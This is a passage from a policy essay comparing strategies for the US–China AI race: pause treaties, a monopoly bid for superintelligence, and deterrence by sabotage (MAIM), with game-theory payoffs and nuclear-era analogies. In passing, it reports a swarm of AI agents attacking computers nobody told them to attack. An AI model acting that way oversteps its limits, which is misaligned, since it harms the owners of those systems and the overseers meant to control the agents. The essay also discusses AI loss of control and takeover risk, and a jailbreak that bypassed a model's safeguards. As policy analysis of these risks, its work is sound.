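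MIRI's staff doubt that people can rely on AIs to help solve the control problem. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes MIRI's Nate Soares, who expects people working on the problem with AIs to settle on wrong answers and press ahead. Soares still calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future so far, and thinks that attempting it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a shutdown. Scher and colleagues argue that early AI systems may be too weak to do the necessary safety research, and that stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. If they are right, the world would remain close to the danger Plan A is meant to avoid during the plan's most valuable years.

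In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, the project's estimate of the chance that something like Plan A happens is 5–20%, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. The game in the previous section assumed that a mutual pause carried no risk. Suppose instead that the pause carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If racing alone carries the same risk, C, the loss from catastrophe, cancels out, and racing alone always has the higher payoff (0.765 − 0.15C against 0.425 − 0.15C). If racing alone carries a 50% risk, which is close to Kokotajlo's view of present conditions, a state does better to pause with its rival whenever C is above about 0.07. A government therefore needs to believe that the pause is much safer than the race, not only that AI is dangerous.

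Plan A assumes that each government will try as hard as it can to cheat, and designs the inspections accordingly. More oddly, its scenario has China act in its own interests but stipulates that the United States makes only good decisions. The plan therefore gives China, the weaker party, a reason to sign, but largely assumes that the United States would consent.

### Who gains from a tie

Alexander argues that China would sign because it is losing the race. A state that expects to come second should welcome an agreement that lets both tie for first.

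The model of Roussel and colleagues shows roughly how large this incentive is. In their case of a clear leader, the leader wins 88% of races when both sides choose alike. Ignoring cheating, if both race, the laggard's payoff is 0.102 − 0.15C. An enforced tie gives it 0.5, so it gains even at C = 0, where catastrophe is no worse than defeat. The leader's payoff from racing is 0.748 − 0.15C, so it prefers the tie only if C is above about 1.65. If the pause instead froze the existing gap, the leader would keep its 88% chance and readily sign, but the laggard would get 0.12, which at C = 0 is only 0.018 better than racing.

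*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* makes the same objection in political terms. The concessions that would attract Beijing, access to American algorithms and time for Chinese firms to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that kept the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Inspections cannot settle this dispute, because the two sides would disagree about what to inspect for.

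China may also not think it is losing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in model quality at about eight months, but notes that China is ahead in batteries, electricity and industrial robots, among other things. A rising power might not accept one of the most intrusive agreements in history to avoid a defeat it does not expect. Kokotajlo replied that if China caught up, the United States would want the deal more, because the side falling behind has the stronger reason to sign. That is fair, but it means that support for the deal would shift from one government to the other as the race changed. The deal would be easiest to sign when neither government was sure who was ahead.

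A leading state might give up its lead because the lead may be too short to use. Six or eight months is not long to solve the control problem, and a state that used that time for caution would have no lead left. It might do better to trade its shrinking lead for a rival's restraint while the rival still values that lead. Kokotajlo also gives a domestic reason. A president could hardly use nuclear weapons to become a dictator at home, but superintelligence would help with that, so many Americans would have reason to support a deal even if they expected their country to win. The project expects the leading companies to oppose the plan strongly and to find patriotic reasons for doing so.

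Sharing is probably the best incentive. In the worked example, halving the winner's advantage lowered the fear needed to sustain a pause by nearly three quarters or more. Plan A shares both research and the use of the finished models, so it does more than the MIRI draft to reduce what a state could win by cheating, but the leader has to give up some of its advantage in advance.

### How earlier agreements ended

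Three agreements from the nuclear age show how differently restraint can end.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in early November 1958, without a treaty or inspectors, while they negotiated a permanent ban. In December 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, though he promised to give notice. France, which was not part of the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The pause ended after 34 months, on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union began a series of more than fifty tests in about two months, including the largest explosion ever made. It had announced the decision two days earlier, but a series on that scale takes months to prepare, so Moscow must have been getting ready while the moratorium still held. The United States resumed testing within two weeks of the first Soviet test.

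Its replacement, the 1963 treaty, did better because it was less restrictive. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, because they were hard to detect, as Scher and colleagues note.

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no inspections. The Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and a Russian president admitted the truth only in 1992. The Soviet Union broke the agreement without leaving it, and for years the other parties could only suspect the violation.

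New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed eighteen inspections a year. Inspections stopped for the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 amid the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. It collapsed because relations had become too bad, not because either side had been caught building a secret arsenal. Even so, New START and its predecessors, beginning with the START treaty of 1991, had kept some limit in place for about three decades.

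In this small sample, inspections make a large difference. A pause that lasted as long as the START treaties would be more than long enough for Plan A and might be long enough for the MIRI draft. But the same political quarrel could bring down an AI treaty sooner, because a state that cheated on a pause might gain a decisive advantage. Under START, a few hidden warheads would not have let Moscow disarm Washington, and both sides kept thousands of legal warheads in case the other cheated.

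### What would tempt a party to leave

The MIRI draft's halt and Plan A's rising ceiling fail in different ways when the parties disagree. Under the MIRI draft, a deadlocked Council leaves the limits unchanged, which favours caution until someone finds a more efficient training method. The treaty then needs tighter limits, and either government can block them. Under Plan A, the parties must negotiate each new step. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators consider it safe, their American counterparts do not, and the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until both agree to a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that a government asked to put its economy at a rival's mercy will want to know how such disputes would be settled. Kokotajlo answered that a deal without a settled procedure would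 still be better than a race, and invited suggestions. The objection seems stronger than the reply, since Washington and Beijing would have to go through a negotiation like this every time the ceiling moved.

A scientific discovery could threaten a pause more than a quarrel between the parties would. In a discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader asked what would hold the deal together if both governments learned of an algorithm so efficient that each could run a superintelligence in secret. Inspectors would be of little use, so each government would have to fear the result enough to refuse to run one, even if it suspected that the other would not refuse. Few leaders would need to be that afraid to sign a pause today.

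The temptation to break the pause also grows as its end approaches. Abraham and colleagues found restraint easiest to maintain while the prize seems distant, but Plan A deliberately brings both countries close to it, then holds their AI at the level of the best human experts for several years. A government that expected the restart to go badly for it would have good reason to resume development early. There is also no agreed test for when the control problem is solved, and the side with more to gain from finishing first will tend to be satisfied sooner.

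### Whether armed forces would accept it

Hendrycks and colleagues object that armed forces want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, a problem that inspections cannot solve. The ability to break into an enemy's networks and fight without supervision makes an AI both hazardous and attractive to a military.

The reply is that a system no one can control is of no use to a military. Kokotajlo argues that nuclear weapons are extremely unlikely to go off by accident and kill their owners, whereas AIs built under present conditions are more likely than not to turn on theirs. This argument is good for superintelligence but poor for anything weaker, because a hacking system that obeys orders nearly all the time is well worth having.

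The MIRI draft leaves existing models in use, permits specialised AI and offers lighter inspection at sensitive military sites. Plan A lets both sides develop AI up to the level of the best human experts. Generals would have to give up only the systems beyond those limits. To accept that, they would have to believe that nobody could control such systems, because a general who expected to control them would see the ban as a loss.

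The difficulty of controlling biological weapons helped persuade the United States to give them up, but not the Soviet Union. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, partly because American planners saw little military use for such unreliable weapons when they already had nuclear ones. Soviet planners knew the same science and built more. Without inspections, the United States could not tell that the Soviet Union had not stopped.

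### Signs that a pause is failing

A government that had joined a pause could watch for several warnings:

- Models trained just below the ceiling keep getting better. Researchers are then getting round the restrictions, and the limit on computation allows more than it did when the parties agreed on it.
- The parties cannot agree to lower a limit that their own technical staff call unsafe. In the MIRI draft, this would happen when an emergency change lapsed after thirty days.
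- A government stops admitting inspectors but says that it still respects the limits, as Russia did three years before New START expired.
- A government declares itself free to resume. Eisenhower's announcement came twenty months before the tests began again.
- One side stockpiles chips, power supplies or idle research staff beyond what its permitted work requires. The Soviet test series of 1961 needed preparations of this kind.
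- A country outside the agreement approaches the ceiling, as France approached the bomb in 1960, and the members cannot agree on what to do about it.
- One government announces that its scientists have solved the control problem, and the other government's scientists disagree.

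## Monopoly: reaching superintelligence first and keeping control

A government that doubts any pause would hold may try to reach superintelligence before its rivals and keep it from them. Supporters argue that a winner strong enough to stop everyone else could end the race and then spend as long as it liked on safety. It would no longer have to rely on its rivals' promises or on their fear of retaliation.

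A state seeking a monopoly must build a lead, protect it from theft and imitation, turn it into a decisive strategic advantage, and stop others from following. The strategy assumes that rivals cannot keep up, cannot copy enough to matter, will not interfere in time, and will give in at the end.

### National project, coalition or consortium

The best-known case for a national project is *Situational Awareness* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner. He expects the American government to take over the leading work by about 2028, partly because a start-up could not keep it secret from Chinese spies. Katzke and Futerman quote his prediction that states with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance" over those without it. In the same year, a congressional commission recommended a similar project, a Manhattan Project for AGI.

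Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, preferred a coalition of democracies. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wanted them to secure their supply of chips, keep chips from adversaries and gain military superiority, while sharing the benefits of AI with countries that sided with them. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which the West would keep the position it held when the Soviet Union collapsed.

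Amodei has since become more worried about speed, and now wants democracies to slow down while staying ahead. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress because AI was increasingly building its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack. He wants outside evaluators placed in every leading company, then common limits among companies in democracies, then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian states. In a second essay, on 30 November, he suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop the next one. But he still rejects a pause, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports, and insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

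Staying ahead of rivals does not amount to a monopoly. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months and describes a contest with no finish line. If China remained 18 months behind, it would build superintelligence 18 months after the United States did. The leading coalition would have to either accept this or use those 18 months to prevent it.

An international consortium would share the monopoly among many states. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed one, called MAGIC, in 2023. It would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban such work everywhere else. If China joined, this would be close to a pause with one exempt laboratory, and it would need much the same inspections as a pause. The Chinese government would probably see a consortium without China as similar to Amodei's coalition.

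### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. In December 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* put the gap at six and a half months, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put it at six to seven. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thinks it could reach nine months.

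Some measurements show a much closer race. Caixin Global (2026) reports a gap of only 2.7% in Stanford University's AI Index. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the model beat the best American models in one ranking of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Exploiting software flaws is of more military interest, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found the model far behind at it.

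However, a gap of a few percent can represent several months of progress. On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points in 2026. That is roughly 5% of GPT-5.2's score of about 152, but it amounts to four months of progress.

Six to eight months is therefore a fair estimate of the American lead in late 2026. This estimate covers only released models, so a company that withheld its best model would be further ahead than the tests suggest.

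### What chips, smuggling and imitation do to the lead

The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. China has so far made few of its own. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, the leading Chinese chipmaker, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's compute. A study cited by Anthropic gives a ratio of only 11 even if Washington tightens its controls, so these estimates are rough.

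An advantage of that size has not produced a lead of more than half a year, partly because Chinese companies obtain American chips despite the export controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. New American restrictions in November 2026 covered remote access through data centres in South-east Asia, and Tencent said that month that its training would slow down. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence expect the gap to widen in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China AI performance gap with US likely to widen*. They also expect Beijing to put more money into domestic chips, and Chinese companies have begun designing models to run on them. Export controls therefore depend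 on China being unable to build a competitive chip industry before the American lead has served its purpose.

The other reason is imitation. Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American models, a method called distillation. They also adopt techniques that American companies have shown to work, buy the same training data and read the same research. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the way cyclists save effort by riding behind another rider, and estimates that without it China would be 13 to 14 months behind. By that estimate, even ending imitation completely would barely bring the American lead within the range that Anthropic wants. It would also be expensive, because the surest way to prevent distillation is to stop selling access to the models, and those sales help pay for the chips.

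A rival could also steal a finished model. *Against racing to AGI* cites a five-level security scale on which only the top level would keep out a determined, well-funded state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and could not reach the upper levels in a few months.

A rival that stole the leader's AI model would end the leader's sole control of it but would not gain the leader's chips. If the leader could run 10,000 copies of an automated researcher, a rival with a sixteenth of the compute could run about 625. The United States might therefore keep a large advantage in research even after a theft.

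The United States has some advantages over China. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have less compute for experiments. Qian also doubts that China's plentiful electricity will help it much while it lacks the chips to use it.

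### Turning a lead into a decisive advantage

In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei compares powerful AI to a new country of ten million people, each as able as a Nobel prizewinner in every field. Such a country would plausibly be powerful, but it is less clear what would happen if the rival got a similar one seven months later.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this doubt precise by imagining AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. A decisive advantage may depend on how far apart the two sides are. A side with level 30 AI might be able to defeat one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Advocates of racing tend to assume instead that at some level N, AI gives its owner a decisive advantage over anyone still at level N − 1.

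They give several reasons why a large lead may be hard to gain. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, especially when a follower can imitate or steal. A rival that sees itself falling hopelessly behind may resort to sabotage. Military strength may also depend mainly on large numbers of drones and other weapons, which AI cannot manufacture quickly while robotics lags. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, similarly asks how a small lead in AI models would turn into military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would stop mattering.

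The usual reply is that AI will speed up its own development. If American companies start improving their models twice as fast, a seven-month lead will contain as much progress as fourteen months did before. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could create a large gap, but point out that a decisive advantage requires somebody to remain in control of the AI, which very rapid progress makes less likely.

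Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include their doubts in a table of payoffs. Advocates of racing might give a state 4 if it races alone and 3 if neither side races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the 4 to 3, so that a state gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. They say that only the order of the numbers matters, but these two are now equal, and a government slightly more hopeful about winning would still prefer to race. Their argument presents the pursuit of decisive advantage as a gamble on fast and controllable progress, but doesn't show that the gamble must fail.

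### Stopping the others from following

A leader with a decisive advantage must use it before it expires. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a rival with a sixteenth of the leader's compute could train an equally capable model about two and a half years later. It would not need to steal anything or acquire another chip, but its researchers would have to keep up with the more efficient methods. An embargo on chips can delay a follower for a few years, but keeping sole control permanently requires someone to police the follower's research.

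China would be hard to police. The United States has three leading AI companies, but *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts dozens of capable ones in China. Disabling the best Chinese companies would leave many others able to continue.

The leader could instead try to persuade its rival to stop. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. A monopoly would leave China in second place at best, so the leader must be strong enough to coerce a nuclear power, or generous enough that its rival would rather submit than resist.

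### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49

The United States once held a monopoly on the atomic bomb, a supposedly decisive weapon. It tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. That four-year lead was several times longer than today's lead in AI.

The American nuclear monopoly ended earlier than most American officials expected. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had thought it might last up to twenty years. In 1949 American intelligence still thought that mid-1950 was the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 the most likely. The physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies had given Moscow the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device was largely a copy.

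The American nuclear monopoly did not allow Washington to dictate terms while it lasted. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin from June. The United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, none of them assembled, and President Truman was unwilling to start a war to preserve the monopoly. This supports Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's point about numbers. Superintelligence could be different because its owner can copy software immediately, but factories would still have to build any new weapons it designed.

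The wartime coalition did not last either. British scientists had helped build the bomb, but Congress cut off nuclear cooperation in 1946, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. A coalition of democracies would face a similar strain if Washington kept the most powerful models for itself.

The Baruch Plan was meant to turn the American nuclear monopoly into an international one. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch, representing the United States, proposed that a United Nations authority own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from mining onward. It would punish violators, and no great power could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of all existing bombs first, and controls afterwards.

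Neither side would stop its own programme first. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, while the talks were under way. The Soviet Union started its first reactor on 25 December. Five days later it abstained when the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted to approve the plan, which went no further. An AI consortium would raise the same problem, because China would have to close its own projects before it could be sure of a real share in the joint one.

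### Whether the race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. Those assumptions are that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about survival. If both are true, a rival has reason to attack the leading project before it succeeds. Loss of control also becomes more dangerous, since an AI that could defeat every army could defeat its owner's, and more likely, since an advantage over all rivals probably requires very sudden progress. Even an obedient superintelligence would give the few people controlling it enough power to overthrow their own democracy.

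A state that races to superintelligence must therefore avoid war, loss of control and tyranny. If it had an 80% chance of avoiding each, and these chances were independent, it would have only about a 51% chance of avoiding all three. The 80% figure is illustrative, and the chances are not independent. Secrecy, for example, might reduce the danger of attack but would make it harder for Congress or the courts to supervise the project.

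Security strong enough to stop spies from stealing the project's work may lead rivals to turn to force, whereas weaker security lets them keep pace through theft. The difference in compute makes theft less of a threat, because rivals with far fewer chips would not really keep pace even with the stolen work.

A large lead would relieve the pressure to neglect safety, but a rival two years behind in AI can still fire a missile at a data centre, and has more reason to if it has no hope of winning. A large lead avoids both dangers only if it becomes decisive before the rival chooses whether to attack. That would take extremely fast progress, which is when Katzke and Futerman think loss of control is most likely.

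A rival that is slow to notice superintelligence presents a better opportunity. Katzke and Futerman dismiss this case because a rival unaware of superintelligence is not racing, so the United States has no need to race either. But a government might expect its rival to start racing later and want to finish first. *Against racing to AGI* cites research that found no good evidence that China was racing to AGI, so this opportunity may have been real in 2025. However, a race can itself alert the rival, and American supporters of a race, including the congressional commission and Amodei, have published their proposals where Beijing can read them.

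Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. The US government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, it should go ahead. Waiting would be the better choice only if an agreement cut the chance of China building one to below 10%. The trap is a strong argument for seeking a verified agreement, but it does not prove that a government without one should stop racing.

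### Whether a wide lead buys time for caution

Supporters reply that the dangers come from a close race and that a safe, wide lead would prevent them. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of a year or two would leave room to slow down at the dangerous moment, but a lead of a month or two would not. Anthropic fears that in a neck-and-neck race companies would skip safety tests and governments would avoid regulating them. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI companies and would gain from restrictions on them, also says they are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety test results by 2025. When testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

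Armstrong and colleagues' race model supports the reply. When teams can see each other's capability, the leader can maintain a level of safety equal to at most its lead divided by enmity. Any more caution would give the runner-up reason to cut its own precautions to overtake. With full enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1, a lead of 0.1 allows only a 10% chance that the AI works as intended, and a lead of 0.5 allows 50%. But halving the enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead, so a leader that frightens its rival while pulling ahead may gain no safety.

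The lead also has to be long enough for the safety work. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but the democracies are only six to eight months ahead. He accepts that they would be overtaken if they slowed down by more than their lead.

ChinaTalk offers a more hopeful calculation. If imitating American models saves Chinese companies six months, and American companies delay each release by an extra six months, the Chinese lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap may hardly change. Limits on American compute would shrink the lead more, but probably not eliminate it. If this is right, the United States could regulate its companies without first getting far ahead or reaching an agreement with China. The estimate depends on how much Chinese progress comes from imitation, which nobody can measure directly.

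A leader must also be willing to stop and use its lead. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer, and the policies implied that more was always better. A government that never says how large a lead is enough can put off caution indefinitely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi notes that Amodei admits a company can set an example of safety from second place, which weakens the case for being first.

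### Signs that a monopoly bid is failing

Several developments would suggest that a leader was not going to keep sole control:

- The gap in months stays the same or shrinks while the gap in compute grows. Imitation, theft or better Chinese methods are then cancelling out the advantage in chips.
- Chinese companies train competitive models entirely on Chinese chips, so that export controls no longer hold them back.
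- A rival matches an ability that the leader has never released or described. It has either stolen the work or made the same discovery.
- Allies sell restricted equipment to China or start projects of their own, as Britain did after 1946.
- The leader reaches the lead it said it needed, then asks for a longer one and does not slow down.
- The leader is ahead on every test but cannot name anything its rival has conceded as a result. The United States was in that position in 1948.
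- The people running the project escape the supervision of their own legislature and courts. The state may then have a monopoly abroad and have lost control of it at home.

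## Multipolar balance: deterring any bid for dominance

A government that distrusts treaties and doubts it can win the AI race may settle for preventing anyone from winning. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the best-known version of a multipolar balance, relies on threats of sabotage. Other versions rely instead on dispersing AI and defending against it.

### How MAIM would work

MAIM starts from the premise that a rival's superintelligence is dangerous whether or not the rival keeps control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a state facing such a project would sabotage it rather than wait to see how it turned out. Because the builders can foresee this, they have little reason to fund a bid for dominance that other states will disable before it is finished, and more reason to build only AI that doesn't alarm those states.

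The threats escalate in five steps. Espionage comes first, because a state has to know what a project is doing before it can interfere. The second step is covert sabotage by insiders or hackers, which leaves the project with a worse model than it expected and perhaps no idea why. The third is open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and the fourth is physical strikes on data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues think are probably unnecessary. The last is wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI. The early steps are cheap and deniable, and each further step gives the target another chance to back down.

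Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default because, in their view, it needs no treaty and governments only have to recognise the situation they are in. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology companies, and the largest AI projects fill enormous buildings that give off too much heat to hide easily. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that security at most AI companies is lax and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

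A state could try to protect its data centres by burying them. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that this would take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the chips underground and replacing them with better ones would be hard. Foreign intelligence services could still recruit employees at the site. Meanwhile, rivals with ordinary data centres would be training better models.

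A default of this kind could easily go wrong, so Hendrycks and colleagues ask governments to maintain it. Each side should explain its escalation ladder in advance, so that the other does not mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. It should also say which projects it would sabotage, mainly those attempting an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AIs conduct AI research without human help, and not data centres that merely serve customers. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop better cyberweapons so that they have less need for missiles, and to build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. They also want inspections, so that no state has to decide on sabotage from spies' reports alone.

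Deterrence is one of three parts of their strategy. Under nonproliferation, governments would track AI chips much as they track enriched uranium, protect the weights of dangerous models from theft, and require safeguards against terrorists seeking help with weapons. Under competitiveness, the United States would, among other things, buy more drones and make more AI chips at home, in case a war over Taiwan cut off the supply. Making chips at home would be prudent, but it would also remove one way China could disrupt an American project.

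### What MAIM presumes about rivals

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, who later helped write the institute's draft treaty, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. It must be impossible to take the unwanted action without crossing a line, and the threatening state must be able to explain that line and see when someone crosses it. That state must also be able and willing to act. The threatened cost must exceed what the target hopes to gain, and the target's leaders must weigh costs and benefits. MAIM therefore assumes that rivals are rational, informed, and both able and willing to sabotage.

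Deterrence only requires leaders to be rational enough to respond to incentives. But Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a president who slowed American AI because of a Chinese threat might look weak at home. A president might therefore refuse a bargain that served the country.

Staying informed about rivals' strength is harder. States can count missiles, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI is hard to count and that two governments may reach different conclusions about who is stronger. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM's supporters underestimate how hard it is to observe a rival's progress.

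Even with a clear view of a rival's progress, a state would have to decide where to draw the line. The rival could move towards superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack, which Wildeford and Delaney call "salami slicing". Anthropic's doubled pace of improvement in October 2026 was a step of this kind. AI produced most of the gain, but people still directed the research, so the company had not crossed the line that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. A state that waited for full automation might see the human share of the work fall from a half to a tenth to a hundredth without any one month's change seeming large enough to object to.

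Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need a precise line. They point out that the United States has hinted it might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, has never said how devastating, and has not had its power grid taken down by one. The point is fair for a power grid, because everybody would notice an outage. AI development is gradual, so a vague line leaves a rival more room to believe it has not crossed it. Hendrycks and Khoja would reduce this ambiguity with constant talks, and with inspections that states obtain by threatening sabotage. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish activity that it needs the inspections to detect.

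### How reliable sabotage would have to be

The worked example from the game theory section can quantify the ability to sabotage that MAIM relies on. Suppose one state races while the other pauses and tries to sabotage the racer's project. With probability q, the sabotage works. The project then ends, both states return to the mutual pause, which is worth 0.5, and the racer also loses 0.1 in ruined equipment and wasted work. If the sabotage fails, the racer continues unaffected.

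With W = 1 and C = 1, a state that races undisturbed gets 0.615, so racing under threat is worth 0.615(1 − q) + 0.4q. This drops below 0.5 once q exceeds about 0.53. At C = 0, where the state considers catastrophe no worse than total defeat, racing undisturbed is worth 0.765 and q must exceed about 0.73. A state that saw no risk of catastrophe would expect 0.9 from racing alone, and only a q above 0.8 would deter it. The governments most eager to race are therefore the hardest to deter, but sabotage does not have to be perfect to deter even them.

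In general, q must exceed T/(T + k), where T is what a state gains by racing undisturbed and k is what it loses from successful sabotage, beyond the project itself. If k is zero, sabotage has to be certain. The political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that advises the American government, make this objection. They argue that a state loses about as much by giving up a project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try.

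The example also assumes that successful sabotage ends a project for good. The table shows what happens if sabotage instead removes only half of the racer's gain, and what happens if it causes the victim a larger loss.

| What successful sabotage does | Chance of success needed at C = 0 | At C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the project, costs the racer 0.1 | 73% | 53% |
| Ends the project, costs the racer 0.3 | 47% | 28% |
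| Halves the racer's gain, costs it 0.1 | No chance is high enough | 73% |
| Halves the racer's gain, costs it 0.3 | 61% | 32% |

If sabotage only halves the gain and does little other damage, a state at C = 0 will race even when it knows the sabotage will work. A government can then deter that state only by threatening something worse.

Sharing the benefits of superintelligence helps here as well. If W falls to 0.5, the 73% in the first row falls to about 37%.

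### Whether sabotage would do more than delay a project

Wildeford and Delaney think sabotage would often fail to end a project. A company can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere, and if it learns to train across many scattered sites, it will not depend on any one of them. MIRI adds that developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to the last good version of a model when something goes wrong. In the war games that Abecassis had seen, the American and Chinese teams usually sabotaged each other, and both continued at a slower pace. He had seen none in which hacking or even missile strikes stopped AI development, though he admits the sample is small.

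Attacks on nuclear programmes support the same conclusion. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have written, damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2009. This gained time, but according to MIRI the worm probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have, and Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 also gained time, but Iraq responded with a larger, secret programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

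MIRI concludes that MAIM would drift from deterrence by denial, which persuades a state that its project will fail, to deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that it will suffer even if the project succeeds. Deterrence scholars generally consider punishment more dangerous. If sabotage only slows a rival seeking world dominance, the state trying to deter it will have to threaten the rival's power stations, ports or armies as well. The last two rows of the table describe the same drift.

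Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be worth threatening even if it would not stop a determined rival. It shows the rival that worse may follow and steers it away from the riskiest methods, above all the recursion. To protect itself, the rival must spend money on defences instead of research. If it builds them anyway and refuses to talk, its intentions are clear, and other states can consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja also want MAIM to hold only for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

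Much of this concedes the objection, since a warning that worse may follow is a threat of punishment, and the next steps presumably include force. But the critics may be setting too high a standard. A state can keep the balance without ending its rival's project, as long as it stops the gap from growing, and in late 2026 a delay of seven months would erase the whole American lead. A commenter who defended MAIM below Wildeford and Delaney's article observed that theft also counts as sabotage on this reasoning, because a state that copies its rival's model closes the gap without breaking anything. Repeated sabotage would be harder, because the target would learn from each attack which weaknesses to repair. Once AI ran its own research, a gap that had taken months to open might also reopen in weeks.

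MIRI would move the line much further back, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Other states could see these activities, and sabotage would have more time to work. But the threat would then stop all frontier development, not just bids for dominance, so MAIM would become a way to enforce a pause and the world would lose some useful AI.

### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

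Even a state able to sabotage its rival may not dare to. The United States suggested in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, as Wildeford and Delaney note. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Most governments also currently regard training AI as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that to change as officials grasp what superintelligence could do.

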